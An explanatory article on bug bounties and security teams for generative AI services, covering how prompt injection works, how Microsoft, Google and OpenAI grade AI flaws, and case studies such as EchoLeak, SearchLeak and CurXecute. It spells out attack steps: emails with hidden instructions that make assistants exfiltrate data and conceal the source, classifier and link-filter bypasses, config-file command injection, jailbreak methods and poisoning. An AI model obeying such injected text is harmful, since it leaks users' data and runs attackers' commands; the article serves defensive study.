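# AI security work in industry: bug bounties for generative AI services and the teams that protect deployed AI products

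## What is an AI service made of, and what is a bug bounty?

A bug bounty programme is a company's standing offer to pay outside researchers who report flaws in its products. Software companies ran such programmes long before generative AI, and since 2023 the largest AI companies have extended them to AI services. An AI service is a product that combines a generative model with instructions, data connections, tools and user accounts. ChatGPT and the assistant inside an office email program are both examples. The companies that sell these services, and many that buy them, also employ security engineers to prevent, find and repair flaws.

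An AI service consists of a language model and the software around it. The model takes in text and produces text, but it cannot open a mailbox or send a message on its own. The software adds these abilities, which create most of the ways to do damage.

### One request through an email assistant

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise the morning's messages and answer anything urgent. The steps below follow OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, and Microsoft's description of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs.

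1. The system prompt comes first. It holds the operator's standing instructions: what the assistant is for, which tools it has (search the mailbox, send a message) and how to call them. The operator controls every word. OpenAI divides this layer into "system" messages, which OpenAI adds itself, and "developer" messages from whoever built the application.
2. Next comes the user's text. The worker controls it, though people do paste in things they have not read closely. In one of OpenAI's examples a user pastes an article on productivity, and its last line asks the assistant to search the user's email for "SSN" (social security number) and forward any matches to a stranger.
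3. The service then looks up relevant emails, chats and files and adds their text to the prompt, a step that Microsoft calls grounding. Microsoft also lists the public web among Copilot's sources. Copilot retrieves only what the signed-in user has permission to read, but that permission has no bearing on who wrote the text. Anyone with the worker's address can put words here.
4. The service joins all of this into one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model generates further tokens from it. Nobody writes this output directly, and everyone whose text went in has some influence over it.
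5. Some of the output may be a tool call, that is, a message addressed to a tool instead of the user. Ordinary software runs the tool, appends the result to the conversation and runs the model again, until the model's output ends the turn. The operator usually chooses the tools. The results can still carry a stranger's words, for instance the body of an email that the search tool found.
6. Last comes the reply. According to Microsoft, Copilot's software first puts the model's output through security, compliance and privacy reviews and generates any commands that the office program needs. The operator controls these checks.

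A person who has never logged in to the service can get text into the model's input through retrieved documents and tool results. OpenAI's written rules rank system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority, so the assistant may use them as information but should ignore any orders in them, unless someone higher in the ranking has delegated authority to them. Getting a model to follow these rules every time is difficult.

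### Why a model has no reliable boundary between instructions and data

Older software had a similar problem, which programmers have largely solved. Many websites keep their records in a database that takes commands in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a fragment of SQL into a web form, and a poorly written program inserts it into a command that the database then runs. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so that the database can never run the contents as a command.

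In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over to language models. A database engine handles commands and stored values differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. His example is a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to approve the application, and the model may comply. This is called prompt injection, meaning text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the text arrives in content the model processes, such as the CV, rather than from the person using the service. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the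 outsider's behalf, and he argues that a model's confusion may never go away entirely.

AI services put each message between special markers that give the speaker's role, such as user or tool. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured what those markers do inside a model. They wrapped passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five different roles and trained a simple classifier to recognise the role from the model's internal activations. Each passage had the same wording under every role, so the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then put the users' messages from 200 real conversations inside tool markers, which is roughly how a stranger's command reaches an agent (an AI system that takes actions through tools). In four open-weight models, text that sounded like a user still registered as the user's despite the tool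 markers, with the classifier giving it a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool's.

This confusion was correlated with successful attacks. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, the attack worked 2% of the time when the injected command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% of the time when it registered most strongly. The classifiers covered models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so the result is weaker evidence about the largest commercial models.

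Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to show that no amount of training could remove the problem completely. A model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and it uses the same table for every source. The word "send" therefore starts out as the same numbers in the operator's prompt and in a stranger's email. Now imagine the best possible guesser, which has to decide from the numbers alone whether a piece of text is trusted. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, its error rate is

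$$P = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - TV)$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie: 0 if their numbers follow the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. Any overlap leaves some error. A second strand of the argument is that training covers finitely many examples, while an attacker can encode the same request in endlessly many ways.

Overlap is certain for the initial embeddings, but later layers of a model mix in position and context, and the proof by Pant and colleagues assumes overlap there instead of deriving it. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make this assumption plausible, at least for the models they examined. The limit applies only to what a model can guarantee by itself, so Pant and colleagues exempt designs in which a separate program outside the model decides whether a tool call may go ahead. They compare the problem to one in computer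 memory, which holds code and data side by side. Attackers exploited this through buffer overflows (data that spills past its allotted space and ends up running as code), and engineers needed about three decades of layered defences to contain them.

Training helps models follow the higher-ranked message when two messages conflict. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) describes training a version of GPT-5 Mini on simple conversations containing such conflicts. Its score rose from 0.84 to 0.95 on a test of conflicts between system and user messages, but stayed at 0.86 on conflicts between system and developer messages. A score of 0.95 is good enough for most accidental conflicts, but it offers little assurance against an attacker who can keep rewording the email until one version works. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*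 (June 2026) also recommends the usual labels and separators as engineering practice, but denies that they form a hard security boundary.

### The vocabulary of bug bounties

The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. This means they can read what they should not, change what they should not, or stop the product working. A chatbot has a vulnerability if it passes one customer's letters to another, but getting a date wrong is only an error.

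A vulnerability record in the public database GCVE shows how most of the terms are used. It describes a flaw in GitLab, a platform where programmers store code and track work, that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue (a work ticket) through prompt injection. The flaw affected versions from 16.0 until the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. The record also lists factors used to grade severity, which reflects how much harm a flaw allows and how easy it is to exploit. An attacker could exploit this flaw over the network, but the attack complexity was high. The record credits a researcher with the username joaxcar, who reported the flaw through GitLab's bounty programme.

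Before a flaw gets that far, someone has to triage the report, which means checking it, reproducing and grading the flaw, and sending it to the people who can fix it. They also check that the report is within the programme's scope, the list of products and kinds of flaw that the company accepts reports about.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number is a public catalogue number that lets everyone refer to the same flaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) puts the catalogue at 327,000 records. Authorised organisations assign the numbers, and the maker of the product, which is often one of them, gets the first chance to do so. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the CVE Program decides instead. The rules forbid basing the decision solely on the fact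 that the product uses AI. Many AI flaws may never get a number, because numbers are for flaws that somebody makes public, and a vendor can fix a minor fault on its own servers without customers having to install anything. According to minutes of the CVE Board, which oversees the catalogue, a working group drafting guidance on AI products thought that most problems arise in the applications, not the models.

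A vulnerability disclosure programme gives researchers a way to report flaws to a company and a set of rules to follow. A bug bounty programme also pays them. Many companies use a hosting platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd to run either kind of programme. The platform publishes the rules, receives the reports and handles any payment. OpenAI's page on Bugcrowd is a typical example. In mid-2024, its rules allowed researchers to test only with their own accounts. If they came across someone else's data, they had to stop, report it at once and delete their copies. They also had to keep the details confidential until OpenAI agreed to publication, which it aimed to do within 90 days. In return, OpenAI promised not to take legal action against researchers who followed the rules, a protection known as safe harbour.

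### Who does the work

Bounty hunters are outsiders whom a company pays for results, and they range from specialists to beginners. In The Record's *ChatGPT’s maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs*, published after OpenAI's programme opened, Bugcrowd's Casey Ellis said the less skilled hunters were keen to learn but "not finding critical issues just yet". Bugcrowd steered them towards its training courses.

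The security engineer at an AI vendor receives bug hunters' reports and can have the product changed. The first difficulty is often reproducing the flaw. Brown and Jaycox (2024), writing from inside Google in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that the same input to the same model may produce a different output. If the attack fails when the engineer tries it, the engineer may have made a mistake, the report may be wrong, or the attack may work only once in a hundred tries.

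A security engineer at a company that uses AI products cannot retrain the model or rewrite the vendor's code, but can control what the product can access. For Copilot, the engineer can set staff permissions, login rules and limits on which files the search covers. Copilot follows existing permissions even when they are too broad, so if a company has left its payroll folder open to all staff, Copilot can use those files to answer any employee's questions.

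### From Microsoft's 2019 guide to the first AI bounties

Companies were grading flaws in machine learning before chatbots became popular. In November 2019, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) published a supplement to the table that Microsoft's staff used to triage ordinary security flaws. The supplement lists threats such as poisoned training data, copying a model by querying it many times, recovering private training records, and coloured light that makes a self-driving car miss a stop sign. Most of these attacks target systems that classify things. The supplement does not mention prompt injection, a term that dates only from 2022.

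OpenAI opened its bug bounty on 11 April 2023. OpenAI (2023) presented the payments, from $200 to $20,000, as an addition to its existing disclosure policy. Pringle (2023) reported in *OpenAI will pay you to join its ‘bug bounty program’* that within about a day more than 500 people had signed up and the programme had accepted 14 flaws, at an average payout of $1,287.50. Most rewards were between $200 and $300, but a single payment of $6,500 raised the average.

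OpenAI's programme covered conventional security and excluded model safety problems, which OpenAI said were "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI teams with Bugcrowd to offer cybersecurity bug bounty program* (2023) noted the exclusion on the first day. People who found a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to produce content its maker forbids) had to use a separate form and got no reward. OpenAI's stated reason does not quite match its rules, though. Prompt injection has no direct fix at its root either, yet under the 2024 rules OpenAI would pay for a problem with prompts and responses if it also had a verifiable security impact on a service in scope. In practice, harm to the service or its users mattered more than whether anyone could repair the cause. OpenAI did not open a public bounty for safety and abuse problems until March 2026, and OpenAI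 (2026) still excluded jailbreaks from it.

Microsoft followed on 12 October 2023 with a bounty for the AI features of its Bing search engine. Miyashita (*Introducing the Microsoft AI Bug Bounty Program featuring the AI-powered Bing experience*, 2023) traced the program to a research challenge earlier that year and to an updated severity classification for AI systems. Rewards ranged from $2,000 to $15,000, and SecurityWeek reported that Microsoft wanted only new, reproducible flaws of critical or important severity.

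Google added generative AI to its existing bug bounty programme two weeks later. That summer, it and other AI companies had made a voluntary commitment at the White House to advance the discovery of flaws in AI systems, and Richardson and Hansen (2023), in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, presented the new rewards as part of fulfilling that commitment. Google's (2023) table of what qualified was more specific than anything OpenAI or Microsoft had announced. Google would pay for a prompt injection that the victim cannot see and that changes the victim's account, but not for a jailbreak in the researcher's own session. It would also pay for extracting sensitive training data, but not public data. Brown and Jaycox wrote that Google received over 140 reports on its generative AI products in the first year, and that about one in six led a product team to make a change, about the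 same rate as in its bounty programme as a whole. The rewards totalled a little over $50,000, compared with more than $12 million paid to researchers across all Google's products in 2022.

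## What kinds of flaws are sought in AI services?

Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, the rules for testing its consumer chatbot, offers rewards for 14 kinds of flaw. Twelve of them could occur in any web application. The other two, which Microsoft calls inference manipulation and inferential information disclosure, require an AI model. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful or false output but does not reward them. Reports can therefore concern ordinary flaws in the software around the model, flaws that work through the model, or bad output, and a single attack can involve more than one of these.

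### Ordinary software flaws

The simplest flaw is poor access control. Suppose a chatbot service gives every conversation a number and sends back whichever conversation a browser requests, without checking who owns it. Anyone who changes the number in the request can read a stranger's chats. In code injection, the service passes an attacker's text to a program that runs it as code, which may give the attacker control of the server.

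In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a script into a page of the service, and another user's browser runs it with that user's login because the script appears to come from the service. Chatbots give attackers a new way to do this. If the website displays the model's replies without disarming any code in them, someone who can influence a reply can plant a script.

Microsoft's August 2023 article *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* introduced a way of grading AI flaws that covers only what the company's older categories miss. It explained that the older categories still apply to many attacks on AI systems. Copying a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from a storage account left open by mistake is information disclosure. Changing the stored weights is tampering, and making the model respond slowly is denial of service.

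Microsoft's bounty took longer to include ordinary flaws. It covered only three AI-specific categories until early 2025, when Microsoft expanded the list to 14 types, according to Techzine's *Microsoft increases bug bounty rewards for Copilot security vulnerabilities*.

An attack can combine the two kinds of flaw. In May 2026 Microsoft disclosed two critical flaws in Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for building agents. PointGuard AI's *Semantic Kernel Lets a Prompt Open a Shell (CVE-2026-25592, CVE-2026-26030)* describes how an indirect prompt injection could exploit them to take over the computer running the agent. Action1's *CVE-2026-25592* rates the severity of one of them 10 out of 10 and classes it as path traversal (CWE-22), in which a program accepts a file path that leads outside the folder it should stay in. Programmers knew about path traversal long before language models existed,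 and Microsoft could fix the flaw by patching the toolkit, without changing any model.

### How Microsoft grades a prompt injection

In 2023 Microsoft set the condition that text inserted into a model's input counts as a flaw only if it substantially changes what the model does, such as a command that makes it perform a completely different task. Inserting irrelevant information is not enough, since anyone can put text into the input by sending an email. Microsoft called the flaw "command injection" at the time, partly because an image can also carry a command. Its current table uses the usual name, "prompt injection".

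Microsoft then grades the flaw by its consequences, as Critical, Important, Moderate or Low, and also considers how easy it is to exploit. For example, an attacker might email a worker whose AI assistant automatically summarises new email every morning. The email contains hidden instructions for the assistant to find the payroll file and send its contents to the attacker. The grade for this flaw depends on only a few facts.

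| What the hidden text achieves | What the worker has to do | Outcome under Microsoft's rules |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends the payroll data to the attacker | Nothing | Critical |
| The assistant puts the data into a link, which carries it to the attacker when someone opens it | Click the link | Important |
| The summary wrongly reports that a meeting is off | Nothing | Content issue, without a severity grade |
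| The attacker tries the text in their own mailbox and affects only their own session | Not involved | No reward |

In the top two rows, the attacker exploits the same weakness in the model to get the same payroll data. The attack that needs a click gets a lower grade because it depends on someone's cooperation. Microsoft has a similar rule for ordinary server software, where a flaw can drop from Critical to Important if exploiting it requires user interaction. Making the assistant take a privileged action is graded as severely as stealing data. If the hidden text made the assistant change the worker's mail-forwarding settings, the grade would be Critical without a click and Important with one.

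The security blog HackingPassion describes two attacks on Copilot: EchoLeak, from June 2025, which needed no user interaction, and Reprompt, from January 2026, which needed one click.

The false summary is the most debatable row, because a worker who misses an important meeting has suffered some harm. In 2023 Microsoft said it would rate a manipulated response as more severe if it reached other users directly or was used in decisions that affected them. In Microsoft's current table, only data theft and privileged actions lead to the top two grades. Google's 2023 table covered more of these cases, including injections into any tool whose response is used for decisions that directly affect victims.

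Google's main entry for hidden injections required that the attack change the victim's account. This wording was oddly narrow on theft, because copying a file does not change the account. A researcher with the payroll attack would have had to rely on a general entry for any bug that clearly met Google's usual standard for a security or abuse issue.

### Altered inputs and planted memories

Microsoft's inference manipulation category also includes input perturbation, in which an attacker makes small changes to a valid input so that the model produces a wrong output. The standard example is an image with slightly altered pixels that a classifier mislabels. In its 2023 article, Microsoft required a clear alteration that consistently produces wrong outputs and has a security impact, so a picture that the model happened to misread did not qualify. Google likewise accepted reliable misclassification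 in a security control, such as a filter that attackers could learn to evade, and excluded errors that gave an attacker no feasible way to do harm.

Some assistants save notes about the user, such as their job or preferences, and load them into the prompt in every session. If injected text gets the model to save a note, that note is loaded into later conversations even after the user has deleted the email that contained the text. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), published by a non-profit foundation known for its widely used lists of security risks, calls this memory and context poisoning and gives an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini as an example. Planted text can spread further in a document collection that many people search through the same assistant, because it reaches everyone whose question retrieves it.

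Neither Google's 2023 table nor Microsoft's classification has a separate entry for planting a note in an assistant's memory. Presumably the grade depends on what the note later makes the assistant do. The repair takes more work than for a one-off injection, since someone also has to find and delete the note.

### What an attacker can learn from a model's answers

A model can repeat parts of its training data word for word. An attacker who knows how a passage begins can enter the opening and let the model continue. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, report that extracting this data works better the more the attacker already knows. Researchers recovered fragments of *New York Times* articles by starting from a single sentence. Some models revealed information such as email addresses at rates above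 8%, though they sometimes named the wrong owner.

Membership inference answers a smaller question, namely whether a particular record was in the training data. That can be damaging enough if the data came from the patients of a clinic for one disease. The attack works because a model usually predicts text it has trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen. In one method that Vassilev and colleagues cover, the attacker trains a number of models, some with the record and some without, and notes each model's loss (its prediction error) on that record. The two sets of losses form two bell curves, whose means and spreads the attacker estimates. The attacker then measures the loss $\ell$ of the target model on the same record and computes

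$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record not in the training data})}$$

If $\Lambda$ is large, the record was probably in the training data. The answer is unreliable when the curves overlap, and Microsoft accepts such a report only if an attacker can be confident enough in the answer.

The grade then depends on how confidential the data are. Microsoft rates reconstructing a confidential training record as Important, and confirming that the record was in the training data as Moderate. Property inference, which means working out something about the confidential data as a whole, such as the proportion of records in a sensitive class, is also Moderate. Google's 2023 table gave "membership inference" as another name for training-data extraction but covered only reconstructed data, so proving only that a record was in the training data would not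 have qualified.

An attacker may also get the model to reveal what another user has typed. Microsoft calls this input extraction and rates it Important at most. But it rates a prompt injection that steals another user's data without requiring a click as Critical, and some attacks seem to fit both descriptions. Microsoft calls its tables guidelines, so the people doing triage can choose which rating to apply.

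### Poisoned training data and backdoors

In data poisoning, an attacker changes what a model learns. The attacker may want to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular word or phrase. AI companies collect training text from across the web, and some public datasets are just lists of web addresses. Vassilev and colleagues explain that an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. The dataset's publisher can guard against this by providing a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if the content changes.

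In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a model and publishes it for other developers to build on, rather than corrupting those developers' training data. Researchers have found that a backdoor can survive further training by the new developer and additional safety training.

Bounty programmes' rules on poisoning differ widely. In 2023, Google accepted reports of backdoors and manipulated training data only where the model's output could change a victim's account or data. 0DIN, a bounty programme for flaws in generative models, rates poisoning as High severity. Microsoft included poisoning from 2023 under the name "model manipulation" but, according to its revision history, removed the category from the Copilot reward table on 16 September 2025 to match the severity classification, whose current version also lacks it.

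Microsoft gives no further reason, but a plausible one is that outsiders can hardly test for poisoning responsibly. The 2023 rules required researchers to show that the poisoning had caused an effect on the finished model. For a commercial model, this would mean tampering with the training of a product that people use. Someone who found a way into the training servers could still report that as an ordinary software flaw.

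### Why a stolen model matters more than a leaked system prompt

Microsoft grades the theft of a confidential model as Critical, the same as stealing a user's data without the user clicking anything. 0DIN puts the disclosure of weights in its highest class, Severe. A stolen copy saves a competitor the cost of training, and the owner cannot get it back. Someone with the weights can also calculate inputs that make the model misbehave, which is much harder to do by trial and error through a website. Vassilev and colleagues therefore say that model extraction is often a step towards other attacks.

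Bug bounty programmes define model theft differently. Microsoft's example is a functionally equivalent copy made from the model's answers alone. Google set a stricter standard, requiring the exact architecture or weights of a confidential model, so a near-perfect imitation would not have qualified. Vassilev and colleagues cite research finding that exact extraction is impossible, and that even a functionally equivalent copy takes a prohibitive amount of computation. Partial theft is more realistic. Other researchers sent specially designed queries to commercial language models, worked out the previously secret size of their internal layers, and recovered one layer of weights almost completely.

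System prompts are much easier to extract. Vassilev and colleagues report that a small fixed set of queries extracted more than 60% of prompts for certain combinations of model and dataset. In 2023 Microsoft included prompt extraction among its new types of vulnerability. It now says that extracting a system prompt is not a vulnerability, and its bounty rules exclude attempts to leak even part of one.

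The reasoning is that a company should never have relied on the prompt staying secret. OWASP (2026) includes "hidden context exposure" in its latest list of risks for language-model applications. Hidden context means the system prompt and anything else the model receives but the user is not supposed to see, such as descriptions of its tools. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that developers should assume people can discover this context and should keep passwords and access tokens out of it. They should also enforce permissions by some other means. If a leaked prompt contains a password, the password is the real problem, and under its 2023 table Google accepted prompt extraction when the text contained sensitive information.

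Vassilev and colleagues point out, however, that a good prompt can reflect considerable expertise and that its owner may regard it as a trade secret. 0DIN recognises prompt extraction as a flaw but rates its severity as Low.

### Harmful and false output

Vassilev and colleagues describe two weaknesses that people exploit when they write jailbreaks by hand. First, a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its training to refuse, and an attacker can word a request so that the model complies, for instance by assigning it a character to play. Second, models can understand more kinds of text than their safety training covers, so a request in a cipher or an uncommon language may not trigger a refusal. Attackers can also automate the search for jailbreaks, using one model to write attempts and another to judge the results.

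Microsoft lists 11 categories of harmful content, including hate speech, self-harm, election falsehoods and help with chemical or biological weapons. It decides only whether a report is in scope and does not grade severity. The weapons category covers only information that is not readily available to the public, and Google likewise excluded harmful answers that were already online. Microsoft's security team cannot accept reports of child sexual abuse material, which must go through a different channel. People also disagree about whether companies should treat jailbreaks as bugs.

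These rules cover false output even less. Google's table put hallucinations (fluent statements the model made up) out of scope. Microsoft has a category for false and misleading content, but it requires an intent to deceive, so a mistake doesn't qualify.

Hallucinations can also fool the researchers. A chatbot asked to run a command may make up realistic output without running anything, and the researcher may conclude that they have broken into the server. Microsoft's exclusions specifically mention this case.

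### How NIST and OWASP divide the same flaws

In the NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by whether the attacker wants to disrupt the service, make it produce wrong results, obtain private information, or get round the owner's restrictions on use. Prompt injection appears under all four aims, so one can tell little about the damage from the name of the technique. This is consistent with Microsoft's decision to grade flaws by their consequences. The taxonomy covers only attacks that exploit how models learn from data, so it leaves out most ordinary software flaws.

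OWASP has separate lists for language models and for agents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the first list is for a model that serves as a component of an application, and the second is for a model that acts, with tools and a memory. The entries overlap, but they line up roughly like this, with each entry's rank or number in brackets:

| Group | OWASP list for language models, 2026 | Sotiropoulos and colleagues, list for agents, 2025 |
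|---|---|---|
| Ordinary software | Supply chain (4), unbounded consumption (6), vector and embedding weaknesses (9), improper output handling (10) | Identity and privilege abuse (3), supply chain (4), unexpected code execution (5), insecure communication between agents (7) |
| Through the model | Prompt injection (1), sensitive information disclosure (2), data and model poisoning (5), hidden context exposure (8) | Goal hijack (1), tool misuse (2), memory and context poisoning (6) |
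| Harmful or false output | Misinformation (7) | Exploitation of human trust (9) |
| None of these | Excessive agency (3) | Cascading failures (8), rogue agents (10) |

OWASP based its 2026 ranking on a vote among practitioners, which carried three quarters of the weight, and a count of real incidents. Invicti writes that OWASP gathered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Prompt injection came first in the vote but would not have made the top ten on incidents alone. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, in Infosecurity Magazine, quotes OWASP's explanation that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

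Many AI flaws may never get a CVE number, so public databases could contain few cases even if attacks often succeeded. The low count therefore can't support Invicti's inference that the defences are working.

Misinformation showed the opposite pattern, ranking near the bottom of the vote and near the top of the incident record. In a hypothetical example from Invicti, a coding assistant invents a flaw and files an urgent ticket, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The same error by an agent with write access to live systems could cause real damage. Bounty rules still exclude plain mistakes, because there is no attacker and often nothing specific to fix.

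Excessive agency, which rose from sixth place to third, is also poorly suited to bounties. It means that an AI system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task requires. A company can create this risk without any programming error, for example by letting an assistant send email when it only needs to read it. A researcher usually has to show what an attacker could do with the extra access. Even then, the rules may exclude the report. Microsoft's early 2026 bounty event for Microsoft 365 Copilot, for instance, excluded agents that users had built insecurely themselves.

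## How does hidden text in an email or web page lead to stolen data?

In January 2025, Aim Labs, the research department of the security company Aim Security, found a real attack similar to the hypothetical payroll theft. An attacker could steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an employee one email. Aim Labs named the attack EchoLeak and reported it privately to Microsoft. The attack used a series of small tricks, each of which got past a different safeguard.

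### EchoLeak: an email to Microsoft 365 Copilot

Copilot adds an email to the prompt only if it seems relevant to the employee's question. Many search systems judge relevance by turning each passage into a list of numbers and picking the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. A short email on one subject is close to few questions. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how Aim Labs therefore wrote one long email, which the search system would split into many passages. Each passage opened with a different everyday subject, such as training new staff or taking leave, then repeated the same instructions. Aim Labs did not know how Copilot's search worked internally, but in its tests Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics.

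Microsoft had installed a classifier to block prompt injections before they reached the model. Aim Labs got past it by phrasing the instructions as requests to the employee, without mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia points out that few good examples of real injections exist for training such classifiers. Injections are also hard to distinguish from ordinary emails, which often contain instructions.

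Once the text was in the prompt, the model followed its instructions to pick out the most sensitive information in the model's context and add it to a web address on the attacker's server. That context could include the chat history, files and Teams messages. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that text from outside the company made the model use data from inside it without the employee's consent. Copilot's permission checks could not prevent this because the employee was allowed to read the data.

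At this point the data was still inside the company. Copilot could not send emails on its own, so Aim Labs first tried to get it to show the employee a link containing the data. Copilot's replies use Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Microsoft's filter removed external links from these replies, but it recognised only the most common way of writing a link. Markdown also lets a writer put the address on a separate line, and links in that form got through, so the attack now worked if the employee clicked the link.

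Aim Labs then replaced the link with an image, because browsers load images automatically. The filter missed this too, but the content security policy on Copilot's web page blocked it. The policy listed the domains from which the browser could load images, which included several Microsoft services but not the attacker's server. One SharePoint service would fetch a web address on request, but only if the employee had accepted an invitation to the attacker's SharePoint site. A Teams service did the same without an invitation. The browser could therefore request the image from Teams, and Teams would fetch the attacker's address, which contained the stolen data.

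The email also contained a request not to mention it, so Copilot did not name it as a source. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study drawn from public information, reports that the victim would see at most what looks like a broken link or image. Security researchers call such an attack "zero-click" because the victim does not have to open the email or click anything, though the victim does have to ask Copilot a question that leads it to retrieve the email.

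Microsoft scored the severity of EchoLeak at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST scored it at 7.5 (high). According to the record in GCVE (2025), they agreed on how easy the flaw was to exploit, but Microsoft rated the damage higher because it judged that the attack crossed from one protected system into another and allowed some tampering.

Reddy and Gujral date the first repairs to April 2025 and the full fix to May. Microsoft made the changes on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral also report, at second hand, that Copilot now strips the unusual kind of link and embedded images from incoming external content, and that companies can restrict its use of outside messages. Aim Security's pages are inconsistent about whether customers could have protected themselves earlier. Ravia knew of no setting that would have helped,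 but according to the questions and answers on Aim Labs' *EchoLeak* page, companies could configure Copilot to ignore external emails, though few would want an email assistant that does that.

### The same product a year later

The repair blocked the route EchoLeak used, but it didn't stop the model from following a stranger's instructions. *SearchLeak*, published in June 2026 by the data security company Varonis, describes another way to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Microsoft had fixed the flaw by then. This time the employee had to click a link, which looked safe because it led to Microsoft's own website. The link contained instructions to find an email and put its title into the address of an image, and Copilot's search feature treated them as a request from the employee. Email titles can be valuable because many services put login codes in them.

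Microsoft's filter neutralised images in Copilot's replies only once a reply was complete. The browser displayed the reply while the model was still generating it, and requested the image before the filter ran. The content security policy again permitted a Microsoft service that fetches outside addresses, in this case Bing's image search. Microsoft had evidently not removed every such service from the policy after EchoLeak.

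Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, although its published table rates a prompt injection that needs a click only Important. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports lower numerical scores of 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs.

### CurXecute: a Slack message that runs code

Injected text can do more damage if the agent works on a programmer's computer. Cursor is a code editor with an agent that can change files and use outside tools. The agent connects to these tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data. Each connection needs an MCP server, a program that gives the agent access to a service such as Slack or GitHub. Cursor lists these servers in a settings file with the command that starts each one, so anyone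 who can add an entry to this file can choose a command for the computer to run.

Aim Labs found a way to do this and reported it to Cursor on 7 July 2025 under the name CurXecute. Abu (2025), in *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells*, describes the demonstration:

1. A developer connects Cursor to the workplace chat service Slack through an MCP server.
2. The attacker posts a message containing instructions in a public Slack channel.
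3. The developer asks the agent to summarise recent messages, and the Slack tool returns the attacker's message with the rest.
4. The agent follows the instructions and suggests a new entry for the settings file.
5. Cursor saves the suggestion to disk before the developer can accept or reject it, and immediately runs the command in the new entry.

Aim Labs used a harmless command that created an empty file. A real attacker could have run any command the developer had permission to run, including one that steals data or installs ransomware.

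The developer's approval failed as a safeguard, though the published accounts differ on how. Abu writes that rejecting the edit came too late. According to Cursor's advisory, which appears in the National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2025-54135 Detail* (2025), the agent needed approval to edit an existing dotfile (a file, usually for settings, whose name begins with a dot) but not to create one. By this account, the attack worked in projects that did not yet have an MCP settings file.

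The flaw received a severity score of 8.6. Cursor added a fix to its code the day after the report and released it in version 1.3 according to Abu, or 1.3.9 according to the advisory. The database classifies the flaw partly as operating system command injection, an ordinary software flaw. Cursor's advisory, as quoted by SecurityWeek, describes the prompt injection as a "separate" vulnerability that an attacker would have to combine with this one. Dividing the work this way is reasonable because Cursor's programmers can control when the editor writes a file but cannot guarantee what a model will do with a Slack message. It also means the fix depends on how well the check on the file works.

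Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* covers a later failure of that check. Cursor protected its settings files with a case-sensitive comparison of file names, but some computers treat upper and lower case as the same. An attacker could therefore use a prompt injection to reach a protected file under a different capitalization and run code again. Cursor fixed this in version 1.7. Check Point Research found a related weakness that could be exploited without the model. Once a developer had approved an MCP entry, Cursor accepted any later change to the entry's command. Someone with access to a shared project could add a harmless entry, wait for a colleague to approve it, and then replace the command.

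### PerplexedBrowser: a calendar invitation that reads local files

Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an agent that can read pages, click buttons and fill in forms for the user. Like most browsers, it can also display files on the user's computer, at addresses that begin with "file://". This is fairly safe in an ordinary browser because only the user decides to open such an address. Comet's agent could also open one if its task seemed to require it. Zenity Labs, the research group of the security company Zenity, reported an attack that used this ability to Perplexity on 22 October 2025.

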